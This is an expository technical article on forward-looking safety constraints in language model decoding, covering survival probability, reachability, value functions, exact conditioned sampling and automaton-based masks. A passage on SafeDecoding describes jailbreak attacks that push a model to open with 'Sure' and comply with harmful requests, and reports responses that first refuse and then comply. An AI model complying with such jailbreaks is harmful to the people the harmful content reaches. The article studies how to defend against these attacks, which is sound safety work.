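# Forward-looking safety constraints in language model decoding: reachability, survival probability and value functions

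## Why a harmless-looking token can lead to a violation

Forward-looking safety constraints are methods for controlling what a language model writes during decoding, the stage at which a trained model turns its predictions into text. They select each piece of the output according to both the text so far and how it may end, while simpler filters check only the next word or the words so far. Looking ahead matters because a model writes in one direction and does not normally go back, so a word that breaks no rule can leave the text with few or no acceptable endings. The methods borrow from constrained decoding (which forces output into a required format, such as valid program code), reinforcement learning, and the branch of control engineering that works out which states of a machine lead to failure.

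### How a model picks the next token

A language model works on tokens: whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens it has produced so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The decoder picks one token from this distribution and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop stops at a special end-of-sequence token or at a length limit. The prompt together with the tokens generated so far is the prefix, and the tokens that follow a prefix until the output ends are its continuation. The probability of a whole output is the product of the steps. For three tokens:

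P(w₁, w₂, w₃ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂)

The simplest way to pick a token is greedy search, which always takes the most probable one. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out that these choices are only locally optimal, because greedy search can miss a very probable word that follows a less probable one. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step.

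The alternative is to draw the token at random according to the probabilities. This draw is commonly adjusted with three settings: temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution, top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. These settings concern likelihood and variety, not safety. From here on, "the base model" means the language model sampling without intervention from the decoder.

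### Rules about a token and rules about a text

A safety rule defines which outputs are acceptable, and a violation is an output, or a point within it, that breaks the rule. Some violations can be detected at a single token. For example, if the rule forbids a particular slur, the violation is the token that completes it, and a decoder can check for that token immediately. Other violations can be identified only from the text as a whole, because a threat may consist entirely of ordinary words, and a sentence that opens with a threat may turn out to be a police report.

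*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the next word could be "her" or "his". Neither word is offensive, but "her" could lead to a description of violence against a woman, while "his" is more likely to be followed by a harmless word such as "coat".

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) argues that a model that generates each token from the preceding ones is poorly suited to controlling many of the attributes people care about, because those attributes depend on the entire text. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with a function r(X, Y), which takes the prompt X and the complete response Y and returns 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. The function gives no label until the response is complete,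 so any number a decoder uses before then is a substitute for that label.

### An example with three first tokens

In a toy case, every output is two tokens long. The first token is A, B or C, none of which is itself a violation. The second token ends the output and determines whether it is safe. A and B each have one safe and one unsafe ending, while every ending after C is unsafe.

| First token | Probability | Chance of a safe ending after it | Share of all outputs: safe | Share of all outputs: unsafe |
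|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Without intervention, the base model produces a safe output 29% of the time. Greedy search violates the rule on every run, because it takes A, the most probable first token, and then the more probable of A's two endings, which is unsafe and has probability 0.9. Beam search also fails, because A with its unsafe ending is the most probable complete output, at 0.45. A decoder that picked B first would reach a safe ending 80% of the time with no further intervention, but B's advantage appears only in the last three columns of the table, not in the next-token probabilities at the first step.

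### Bans and penalties

A local rule is a ban or penalty based only on the next token or the text already written. The crudest example is a list of forbidden words. Decoders enforce such a list with a hard mask, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines as adding minus infinity to the logit of every forbidden token and leaving the other logits unchanged. After softmax, the forbidden tokens have probability zero, and the probabilities of the remaining tokens keep their proportions and sum to one.

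Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how often GPT-2, an early model that is very small by current standards, produces toxic text. They took about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. For openings that were not themselves toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among the 25 was 0.48. Setting the probability of every word on a list of profanities and slurs to zero lowered that chance to 0.43, a reduction of only about a tenth. Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity detectors rely heavily on swearwords and slurs, which should make a ban on those words look more effective than it is.

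A softer local rule gives tokens penalties or bonuses instead of banning them. In the same experiments, a method called vocabulary shifting learned how strongly each token is associated with toxic or non-toxic text and raised the logits of the non-toxic ones. The figure fell to 0.39. The weakness, as *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) observes, is that a token has the same score in every context. The paper also describes how blocklists used to clean training data miss harmful pages that contain no listed word and remove harmless pages that use one in an academic or explanatory way.

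A local rule can also use context. In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) append each candidate token to the text so far, take the model's internal representation of the result, and score it by which side of a learned boundary between toxic and non-toxic text it falls on. This classifies sentences far better than a word list does. But the score is still based on the text up to and including the candidate token, so it reflects what may come later only if the representation happens to contain that information.

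In the toy case, the list removes none of A, B and C because all three are permitted words. None of them makes the text so far objectionable, so a penalty on objectionable text leaves their probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*, which introduced one of the early forward-looking methods for toxicity, criticizes such token elimination for disregarding future tokens and the meaning of the complete text.

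In tests by Gehman and colleagues, 327 openings led to toxic text with every model and every method. These openings look like real-world counterparts of A. Many were already toxic, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of-", which has no words worth banning.

### When the ban arrives at the last step

Blocking a violation at the last token works only if a safe token is still available. In the toy case the unsafe endings are single tokens, so a hard mask can forbid them. After A, the mask removes the unsafe ending and the probability of the safe one rises from 0.1 to 1. After B, it rises from 0.8 to 1. After C, the mask removes every token, so the remaining probabilities sum to zero, the rescaling divides zero by zero, and the decoder has no token to emit. C is a doomed prefix, one from which every possible continuation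 ends in a violation. By the time the mask applies, the decoder can only stop, back up, or replace the answer with something else. Einbinder and colleagues have to assume for their own filter that at least one token remains at every prefix the decoder can reach. They call the assumption mild as long as the threshold is not too strict. That seems fair for ordinary text, with tens of thousands of candidate tokens, but the assumption fails at C for any threshold above zero.

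Masking also changes how often each acceptable output appears. The base model writes A followed by its safe ending in 5% of outputs, and the masked decoder writes it in 50%. *Attention Meets Reachability* makes the general point that masking does not reproduce the base model's distribution over acceptable outputs, because that would require weighting each candidate token by the probability that the text eventually completes successfully. The mask applies no such weight, so the model writes A as often as before and must then write a safe ending that it would rarely have produced. In real text, such endings can read badly.

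Penalising unsafe endings instead of banning them avoids leaving the decoder with no allowed continuation, but it gives up the ban's guarantee. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) distinguishes masking, which removes continuations from the set that the decoder can emit, from reweighting, which only changes their probabilities. After C, every ending is unsafe, so a penalty applied equally to all of them cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled, and a violation is certain.

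### Reweighting with a second model

Two well-known methods get their adjustment from another language model. DExperts, from 2021, runs three models side by side: the base model, an "expert" fine-tuned on desirable text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on undesirable text. With z, z⁺ and z⁻ for their logits, the next token comes from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

which amounts to multiplying each token's base probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α. A token gains if the expert finds it likelier than the anti-expert does, and α sets the strength. Liu and colleagues trained the pair on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with α = 2, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.52 for GPT-2 Large to 0.13. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a larger model finds the text, rose from 25 to 32, so the cleaner text was somewhat less fluent.

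That is a much larger effect than a word list achieves, and the toy case suggests why. Suppose the expert had learned exactly the base model's safe outputs and the anti-expert exactly its unsafe ones. Safe outputs begin with A, B and C in the proportions 0.17, 0.83 and 0, and unsafe ones in the proportions 0.63, 0.08 and 0.28. With α = 1, the formula then lifts B from 0.3 to about 0.96, cuts A to about 0.04 and removes C. The two models learned from complete texts, so the ratio of their probabilities carries information about the endings even though the decoder never examines one. In the same way, the toxic model gives "her" more weight than "his" after "he grabbed".

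That is a strong assumption. Real experts are trained on comments from another source, and if A, B and C happen to be equally common in the good comments and the bad ones, the ratio is 1 for all three and has no effect. To predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have some attribute, the auxiliary model must implicitly account for the likely continuations, and Weng and colleagues argue that this ability is hard to train reliably. DExperts may have some foresight, but users cannot tell how much, because it provides no number they could compare with how outputs actually end.

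Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, turned a second model against jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with a harmful request. They noticed that under such an attack the word "Sure" dominates the first step while openings of a refusal, such as "Sorry", remain among the top candidates. Their expert is a copy of the model fine-tuned on its own refusals of harmful queries. The decoder restricts the choice to tokens that rank high in both models and scores each one as

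p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x)),

where p comes from the original model and p′ from the expert. It does so for the first two tokens only, and everything after that is normal decoding. On the open model Vicuna-7B, the success rate of one attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt fell from 100% to 4%, and the slowdown was 7%.

The token "Sure" looks harmless, but it commits the reply to complying with the request. SafeDecoding exploits the way openings lead to refusal or compliance, without computing anything about the particular reply being generated. No check remains if the reply turns harmful later. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied. They call this rare, but it is about one response in eight. Their attack success rate would also miss these cases, because it counts an attack as defeated whenever a stock refusal phrase appears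 in the response. Their second measure, harm ratings by GPT-4, does not have this flaw, and it also improved sharply.

Later work has kept to single steps for practical reasons. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) intervenes only on the first token. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which addresses copyright risk, starts with a limit on how far the distribution over whole outputs may move from that of a safe model. It finds this problem computationally intractable, so it splits the limit into an allowance for each token.

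### What a builder has to decide

A decoder that takes the ending into account requires five decisions, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. **What to compute.** Whether a safe ending exists at all separates C from A and B. It does not separate A from B. For that the decoder needs the survival probability, the chance that the base model finishes safely from the prefix, which is 0.1 after A and 0.8 after B. Some rules call instead for a measure of how close the text comes to a violation.

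2. **How to compute it.** The toy case has a table. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which makes roughly 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens. Exact calculation is feasible for some rules that a program can check, and otherwise the builder samples continuations or trains a predictor.

3. **How to act on it.** The decoder can remove A, make it less likely, or change the model's internal state before the scores come out. Removing A also discards the 5% of outputs that would have begun with A and ended safely.

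4. **What it costs.** Any estimate for several candidates at every step takes time, and each change to an output that was safe already is a loss in quality with no gain in safety.

5. **How to check it.** The safety of complete outputs is what counts, and a count of refusal phrases can miss a reply that refuses and then complies. An estimate of 0.8 for B also describes the base model's behaviour after B. If the decoder goes on intervening, the true figure is a different one, and the builder has to measure it on the outputs of the modified decoder.

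## What to compute about the future

A decoder can compute whether a safe ending exists, how probable one is, how close the text comes to a violation, or how good an ending it could reach by choosing tokens carefully. These measures can give very different results for the same prefix, so a builder has to choose one before estimating anything.

### Prefixes as states

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, treat generation as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Generation meets this condition because the state is the entire prefix. Each token leads to one new state, the prefix with that token added, with the probability the model assigns to the token. If outputs have at most L tokens, the states form a finite tree with the prompt at the root and the complete outputs as leaves. Nazeri,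 Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, put the number of leaves on the order of |V|^L, where V is the vocabulary.

Here s is a prefix, sv is that prefix with the token v added, and p(v | s) is the base model's probability of v. At each leaf, a judge sets r to 1 if the output is safe and 0 if it is a violation. Each quantity below is computed from the leaves back to the root. The quantities differ in how they combine the values of the prefixes sv to get the value of s.

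### Whether a safe ending exists, and how probable it is

The existence question has a yes-or-no answer, e(s). At a leaf e equals r, and before that

e(s) = 1 if e(sv) = 1 for at least one token v with p(v | s) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

In the toy case, e is 1 after A or B and 0 after C. *Attention Meets Reachability* applies the same test to formal grammars. A prefix is completable if some continuation makes the whole string acceptable, and a token is admissible if the prefix stays completable after it is added. Both properties depend only on the rule, not on the model's probabilities. In practice, a decoder may be unable to produce a completion that exists in principle, because it needs more tokens than the length limit leaves or tokens that top-k sampling has already discarded.

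For ordinary prose, asking whether a safe continuation exists is usually uninformative because the answer is yes. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the model can always produce the end-of-sequence token. If the judge accepts a broken-off answer as safe, any prefix that has not yet broken the rule therefore has a safe continuation. The question is far more useful for format rules, where stopping early leaves an invalid file. In the toy case, C has no safe continuation only because a second token is required.

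The survival probability h replaces "at least one" with an average. Again h equals r at the leaves, and

h(s) = Σᵥ p(v | s) × h(sv).

At the start of the toy case, this gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.29, the share of safe outputs found earlier. In reinforcement learning, a function like h is called a value function. It scores a state by the expected result of following a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) from that state. Einbinder and colleagues use this term for h, with the base model as the policy.

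Kapoor and colleagues compute the complement, the total probability of all harmful outputs up to the horizon. They illustrate it with a tree in which greedy decoding ends in a refusal, but harmful outputs on the other branches have a total probability of 0.28. Greedy decoding is misleading in the opposite direction in the toy case, so a single greedy output is weak evidence about h.

### The best result a controller could reach

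Suppose a controller picks every remaining token and wants a safe ending. The average then becomes a maximum:

V*(s) = maxᵥ V*(sv), with V* = r at the leaves.

This gives 1 after A, 1 after B and 0 after C, the same values as e. With a yes-or-no judge and a free choice of tokens, the controller can reach a safe ending whenever one exists, so the two recursions give the same values.

Reachability and V* differ once the judge gives graded scores, because V* is then the score of the best ending. They also differ when something other than the controller supplies some of the later text, such as a user's next message or a web search result. The recursion then takes a maximum where the controller chooses and an average where it does not (or a minimum, if the builder assumes a hostile user). If an outside source supplied the token after A with the base model's probabilities, A's value would drop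 from 1 to 0.1.

A maximum also ignores how unlikely the safe ending is. V* would still be 1 after A if that ending had a probability of one in a million, and a decoder that forced it would probably produce text that no reader wants.

### The worst margin along the way

Control engineers often want to know how close a machine comes to failure. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, measures this as the minimum of the machine's safety margin over time. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies the method to a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. The failure is sweets spilling onto the table, but the spill becomes inevitable earlier, when the arm pulls up the bottom of the bag too fast, and slowing down after that does not prevent it.

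The method needs a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. For collisions it is usually the distance to the obstacle. If f(s, a) is the state that follows action a, the value function satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

The inner maximum assumes the best available action at every step, and the outer minimum keeps the lowest margin along that path. V is negative in the states from which the robot fails whatever it does. Control theorists call this set a backward reachable tube. For text, the action is the next token and f(s, a) is the prefix with that token added.

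To try this on the toy case, suppose a classifier gives the prompt a margin of 1, the prefixes A, B and C margins of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, every safe ending 0.5 and every unsafe ending −1. Then

- V after A is min{0.2, 0.5} = 0.2
- V after B is min{0.6, 0.5} = 0.5
- V after C is min{0.4, −1} = −1

and V at the start is 0.5, by way of B. C looks twice as comfortable as A if one reads only its own margin, and the recursion corrects that. V also ranks B above A, but because B's path stays further from the line. The number contains no information about how often the base model would take the bad ending.

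Nakamura and colleagues make two changes to the recursion so that it can be learned. One is to average the value over possible next states instead of using the value of a single next state, because their robot plans inside a learned simulator whose predictions can be random. The sign of the averaged margin is then no longer a reliable test of safety. If the base model continues after B, the expected margin is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2, which is positive even though one continuation in five is a violation. For more caution, they suggest using a risk measure or the worst of several samples.

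The other change is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ E[V(next state)] }.

Discounting by a factor γ < 1 guarantees that repeated updates converge to a single function V, but it also makes distant failures count for less. Suppose a text's margin stays at 0.4 until it falls to −1 at a violation that no choice of tokens can avoid. With γ = 0.99, V is negative when the violation is fewer than 125 tokens away and positive otherwise, so a prefix can pass the check even when a violation is unavoidable.

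### Unavoidable for whom?

The same prefix can be safe or lost depending on who writes the rest. For the toy case, the chance of a safe ending is:

| Prefix | A controller chooses every token | The base model samples | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C leads to failure in every column. From A, a controller can reach a safe continuation, sampling stays safe one time in ten, and greedy decoding fails. If a decoder accepts A because a safe continuation exists, but then lets the base model sample the rest, it will fail nine times out of ten. A decoder that rejects A because greedy decoding fails there may discard a prefix it could have steered to safety.

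The quantity should therefore match what the decoder will do next. If the decoder intervenes once and then lets the base model generate the rest, h is the right quantity. If it will account for safety in choosing every token, V* is closer. Most decoders fall in between, and for them Einbinder and colleagues define the value under an arbitrary policy q, which follows the same recursion as h but with q's probabilities in place of p's. This is somewhat circular when the decoder picks tokens by their value, because doing so changes q and therefore the value.

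Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, draw the same distinction for robots. They note that physical actions are harder to handle than text because a robot's next state also depends on the world, whereas adding a token fully determines the next prefix. They study a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and they leave its weights unchanged. For each candidate action they define a feasible-future mass, which in its simplest form is the probability that this policy goes on to finish the task within a safety budget. The state must include the unspent part of that budget. A mass of zero means that this policy never finishes safely after the action, though they state explicitly that another controller still might.

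Nguyen and colleagues work through an exact example with four actions, which the policy picks with probabilities 16/27, 8/27, 2/27 and 1/27. The most likely action breaks a safety condition at once, so a local check removes it. The second passes the check but can't lead to a safe finish, and they call it a "safe dead end". The third leads to a safe finish a quarter of the time, and the fourth always does. Multiplying each action's probability by its feasible-future mass, which is its chance of leading to a safe finish, leaves the third and fourth with weights in the ratio 1 to 2. The fourth therefore gets two thirds of the probability, although it was the least likely under the policy.

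The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues give only modest support to the lookahead term. In six simulated settings, their decoder lowered the mean safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, and task completion stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy. But the decoder used a fixed score built from recent failures and monitor readings, which they say is not a calibrated estimate of the feasible-future mass. Compared with the same decoder with the score's weight set to zero, the full decoder reduced violations in five settings and mean cost in four, but it worsened cost, violations and success in one navigation setting. In a more direct test, the robot could make one decision per episode based on four simulated continuations of each candidate. Completions without any safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, in a comparison they label exploratory.

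These results also show why the definition of a safe ending should include completing the task. In one object-fetching setting, a competing decoder that scored only the next block of actions cut the safety cost by 80%, but it succeeded in only 31% of episodes, against 49% for the unmodified policy, and its episodes were much shorter. The equivalent for a language model would be to refuse or stop whenever the text looks risky. If the survival probability counts such endings as safe, optimizing it will encourage them.

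### Sampling only the safe outputs

Once h is known there is an exact way to sample from the base model's safe outputs and nothing else. The target is the base model's own distribution with the violations struck out and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. For a single token, Bayes' rule gives

P(v | s, safe ending) = P(v | s) × P(safe ending | sv) / P(safe ending | s) = p(v | s) × h(sv) / h(s).

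So the decoder multiplies each next-token probability by the survival probability after the token and divides by the survival probability before it. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves this for any prefix with h(s) above zero and identifies it as a Doob h-transform, a standard construction for conditioning a Markov chain on a future event. In the toy case:

| First token | Base probability | h after the token | New probability |
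|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.29 = 0.172 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.29 = 0.828 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The new probabilities already add up to one, because h at the start is by definition the sum of the products in the numerators. At the second step, the probability of the safe ending after A rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1, and the probability of the unsafe ending falls to 0.

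Over a whole output the factors cancel in a chain. The h after the first token appears above the line at the first step and below it at the next, and so on to the end, which leaves

P(output | safe) = P(output) × r / h(prompt).

The exact sampler multiplies the probability of every safe output by the same factor, here 1/0.29. A and B, each with its safe ending, therefore keep their original probability ratio of 5 to 24, which a hard mask at the last step does not preserve. Nguyen and colleagues prove a more general result, which implies that no other distribution without violations is closer to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the new and the old probabilities. For the exact sampler, this divergence equals log(1/h(prompt)), so the decoder has to change the original distribution more when safe outputs are rarer.

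The derivation does not require the model to write from left to right. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) uses the same transform for masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. It also notes that rejection sampling is a much simpler way to get the same distribution when safe outputs are not too rare. The unmodified decoder writes complete outputs until one is acceptable, so no prefix values are needed. In the toy case this takes 1/0.29, or about 3.4, attempts on average.

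Sampling complete outputs and keeping only acceptable ones fails when acceptable outputs are rare. In *LatticeBridge*, Alpay and Kilictas (2026) trained a small language model to write sentences containing up to three required phrases. On 993 tasks from the CommonGen benchmark, keeping the best of 16 samples never produced a sentence with all the required phrases. At a survival probability of one in a thousand, rejection sampling needs an average of a thousand complete outputs for each one it delivers.

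When safe outputs are rare, the judge's mistakes cause another problem, which better computation does not solve. The transform conditions on the judge's verdict, so even an exact sampler would return the violations that the judge wrongly passes. Suppose a judge passes every safe output and 1% of violations. If the base model's outputs are safe with probability h = 0.29, about 2% of the outputs the judge passes are violations. If h = 0.001, about 91% are, because the wrongly passed violations outnumber the safe outputs. For prompts where the base model almost never answers safely, a fixed refusal may be better than an exact sample from the outputs the judge accepts.

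### Why survival probability does not drift

Under the recursion for h, the current value of h equals its average after the next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This property makes h a martingale under the base model. Einbinder and colleagues state the same property for their value function and use it to derive their bound on unnecessary interventions.

When the next token is sampled from the base model, h stays the same on average, because it is already the best forecast available from the prefix. If the next token were expected to raise the forecast, the present forecast would be too low. The value of h can still change a great deal within a single output. In the toy case, it goes from 0.29 to 0.1, 0.8 or 0, and then to 1 or 0 when the output ends, but the average over all outputs is 0.29 at each stage.

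The value h is a martingale only when the base model generates the text. Under the transformed sampler, its average after the first token is 0.172 × 0.1 + 0.828 × 0.8 = 0.68, because that sampler favours tokens with higher h. Even under the base model, V* falls from 1 to an average of 0.8 after the first token and 0.29 at the end, because it assumes careful choices that the base model does not make. A learned estimate of h may not be a martingale either, as Einbinder and colleagues warn about their own classifier. If the estimate tends to fall as the base model writes, it was too optimistic at the start.

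### Horizon, reversal and degree

The recursions leave open how far ahead the decoder looks, whether later text can undo a violation, and whether harm comes in degrees.

With a horizon of one token, every method here reduces to a local rule. A longer horizon catches more violations, but it also changes the scale of h. If each token carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation, the probability of survival is 0.90 over 100 tokens and 0.37 over 1,000. A cut-off such as "reject anything below 0.5" is therefore stricter for a long reply than for a short one. The builder also has to decide how to treat outputs that reach the length limit unfinished. *Attention Meets Reachability* counts an output as accepted only if it closes with the end-of-sequence token, so an unfinished text fails even if nothing in it is objectionable.

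Nazeri and colleagues assume that if a prefix is harmful, every extension of it is harmful too. This assumption is common in the verification of machines, where a robot's later movements cannot undo a collision. It makes the violation absorbing, which simplifies the calculation because h is zero from the first harmful prefix onward and there is no need to explore the branches beyond it. The worst-margin recursion has the same assumption built in, since a minimum over time stays negative once the margin has been negative.

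An answer that looks toxic partway through can still end up healthy. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a user asks whether to text someone who is bad for them. After the words "don't block", the probability-weighted score of the possible answers is 0.2 healthy, 0.7 toxic and 0.1 gibberish. If the next word is "him", the answer is certain to be toxic, but "don't block your healing" counts as healthy. A decoder that declares an absorbing violation at "don't block" sets h to zero and loses the healthy answers, while one that waits for the complete text keeps h at 0.2.

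The right treatment depends on the rule and on how the text reaches the reader. A working recipe for a poison is still harmful if a warning follows it, but a threat may become harmless if later text shows that it is a quotation. If the reader sees each token as it appears, later words cannot undo what the reader has already seen, so the absorbing version is more accurate. Developers who want that version have to enforce it, because an ordinary classifier can label a prefix harmful and the longer text harmless. A flag that stays on once the classifier has labeled any prefix harmful is enough.

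The remaining choice is between a yes-or-no judge and a graded one. The recursion for h works unchanged with scores between 0 and 1, but the result is then an expected score, not a probability. A value of 0.5 could mean that every continuation is mildly rude, or that half are harmless and half are as bad as possible, and these cases call for different responses. Applied to graded scores, the Doob formula weights each output in proportion to its score, so an output rated 0.5 gets half the weight of one rated 1.

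Alpay and Kilictas deliberately use a graded target. They weight each output by exp(−λd), where d measures how much of the required text is still missing at the end. As λ grows, the distribution concentrates on outputs that meet the whole requirement, if any exist. At moderate λ, near misses still get some weight, which helps guide a search when complete successes are too rare to find by chance, but some of the sampler's outputs will break the rule. Turning the graded score into a yes-or-no rule avoids this, but the builder has to pick a cutoff, and h then depends on it. Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 can change a prefix's survival probability without any change in the model or the text.

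## Exact lookahead for rules that can be written down

A short program can check some rules by reading the output from left to right and storing a little information about what it has read. Examples are "never write this string", "issue only these commands" and "produce a valid database query". For these rules, a decoder can determine exactly whether an acceptable ending still exists after each candidate token at every step. The survival probability also depends on the language model, so builders usually have to approximate it even when the rule is fully specified.

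### From a rule to a mask

The simplest way to write such a rule is as a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, connected by arrows that are each labeled with a token. One state is the start, and one or more are accepting states. A program reads the output token by token, following the matching arrow from each state to the next. The output obeys the rule if the final token leads to an accepting state.

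Suppose an assistant that manages files may write either "read" and a file name, or "delete", a file name and "confirm". If each of these items is one token, the automaton looks like this:

| State | Text so far | Permitted next token | Fewest tokens to an accepting end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | "read" or "delete" | 3 |
| 1 | "read" | a file name | 2 |
| 2 | "delete" | a file name | 3 |
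| 3 | "delete" and a file name | "confirm" | 2 |
| 4 | a complete command | end-of-sequence | 1 |

The end-of-sequence token leads from state 4 to the accepting state.

Before generation starts, a program marks the accepting state, then marks every state that has an arrow into a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. A state that stays unmarked is dead, because no sequence of tokens leads from it to the accepting state. During generation, the program tracks the current state and masks every token that has no arrow from that state or whose arrow leads to a dead state.

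For a list of forbidden strings, each state records how much of a forbidden string the latest characters match, and a full match leads to a dead state. In the toy case, the state after C is dead, so the mask removes C at the first step and keeps A and B.

Tokens complicate this slightly, since one token can stand for several characters or for part of a word. Builders usually write the rule over characters, and the program follows all of a token's characters before it checks the resulting state.

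A finite automaton cannot check brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it would need a new state for each level. A context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules like those that define programming languages, can express this nesting. *Attention Meets Reachability* compiles such a grammar into a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack that records what is still open. The same test now applies to the state and the stack together. The paper also proves that two grammars that accept the same strings give the same mask after every prefix, so how the grammar is written affects only the speed.

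At each step, the program checks whether the new prefix can still become an acceptable output. If it required the prefix to be acceptable already, it would reject both "read" and "delete", since neither is a full command, and the decoder could never start. Checking only whether the text has broken the rule so far would be too lenient, because C passes that check. The mask permits the end-of-sequence token only when the text so far is itself acceptable. Every permitted token therefore keeps the prefix completable, and every output that reaches the end-of-sequence token obeys the rule.

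### When the length limit comes first

That guarantee does not cover outputs that never reach the end-of-sequence token. Suppose the file assistant may write at most three tokens. The mask permits "delete" because a valid completion exists, but the full command takes four tokens, so generation stops before the command is complete. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer version of the same failure, in which a model writing JSON keeps opening braces. The mask permits each one because closing braces could follow, but the model reaches the token limit before it closes them all.

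The plain mask accepts a token if some valid completion of any length exists. Dang and colleagues accept it only if a completion fits into the tokens that remain. To their knowledge, the widely used masking systems, including Outlines and XGrammar, apply the any-length test. The stricter test needs the same backward marking, with a step count added. For an automaton state z and outputs padded to n tokens,

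βₙ(z) = 1 if z is accepting, and 0 otherwise

βₜ₋₁(z) = 1 if some token leads from z to a state z′ with βₜ(z′) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

So βₜ(z) is 1 exactly when a completion from z fits in the remaining n − t tokens. With a limit of three tokens, β₁ is 0 for state 2, and the mask removes "delete" at the first step. The output is then certain to be a valid command, but it will be "read" even if the user asked for a deletion.

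Dang and colleagues tested both masks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 requests, each requiring a function call of at most 128 tokens. With four parallel samples per request, which a later step reweights, outputs from the any-length mask satisfied the rule in 95.3% of cases for JSON and 98.1% for a Python-like format. Sixteen samples raised these figures to 95.4% and 99.2%. The length-aware mask reached 100% in every setting.

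### Keeping one completion in hand

The table of βₜ values requires a list of all states, which for some rules is too long to write down. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) covers models that translate a sentence into a graph of its meaning. In the paper's notation, an entry such as "Patient +2" points to a concept two places ahead, which the model has not yet written. The state has to include every such open reference and the graph built so far, which must contain no cycles.

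Zhang's decoder, accepting-path decoding, avoids the list by always storing one complete, verified ending for the current prefix. It starts with a verified ending for the empty prefix. Let h be the next token of the stored ending. At each step the decoder

1. goes through the tokens that the model ranks above h, starting with the highest;
2. for each one, has a simple procedure propose an ending, and runs that ending through the automaton to check that it leads to acceptance within the remaining length;
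3. emits the first token that passes and stores its new ending, or, if none passes, emits h and keeps the rest of the old ending.

Either way, the decoder again has a verified ending that fits, so it always finishes with an acceptable output and never takes back a token. The proposal procedure may miss endings that exist. The decoder may then reject a token that the model rated more likely, but it cannot reach a dead end.

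Zhang fine-tuned a model with 0.8 billion parameters and tested it on 1,132 sentences. The output limit was 68 tokens, which about a tenth of the reference graphs exceed. A plain mask left 74 graphs cut off, and accepting-path decoding completed all of them. The average score, which measures overlap with the reference graph and counts an invalid graph as zero, rose from 86.3 to 91.3 out of 100. At a limit of 78 tokens, it rose from 89.3 to 91.7. All of the gain came from graphs that the plain mask had cut off. On graphs that both decoders finished, accepting-path decoding scored lower, which reduced the test-set average by less than a tenth of a point. On another graph notation, the gains at two comparable limits were 6.4 and 3.2 points.

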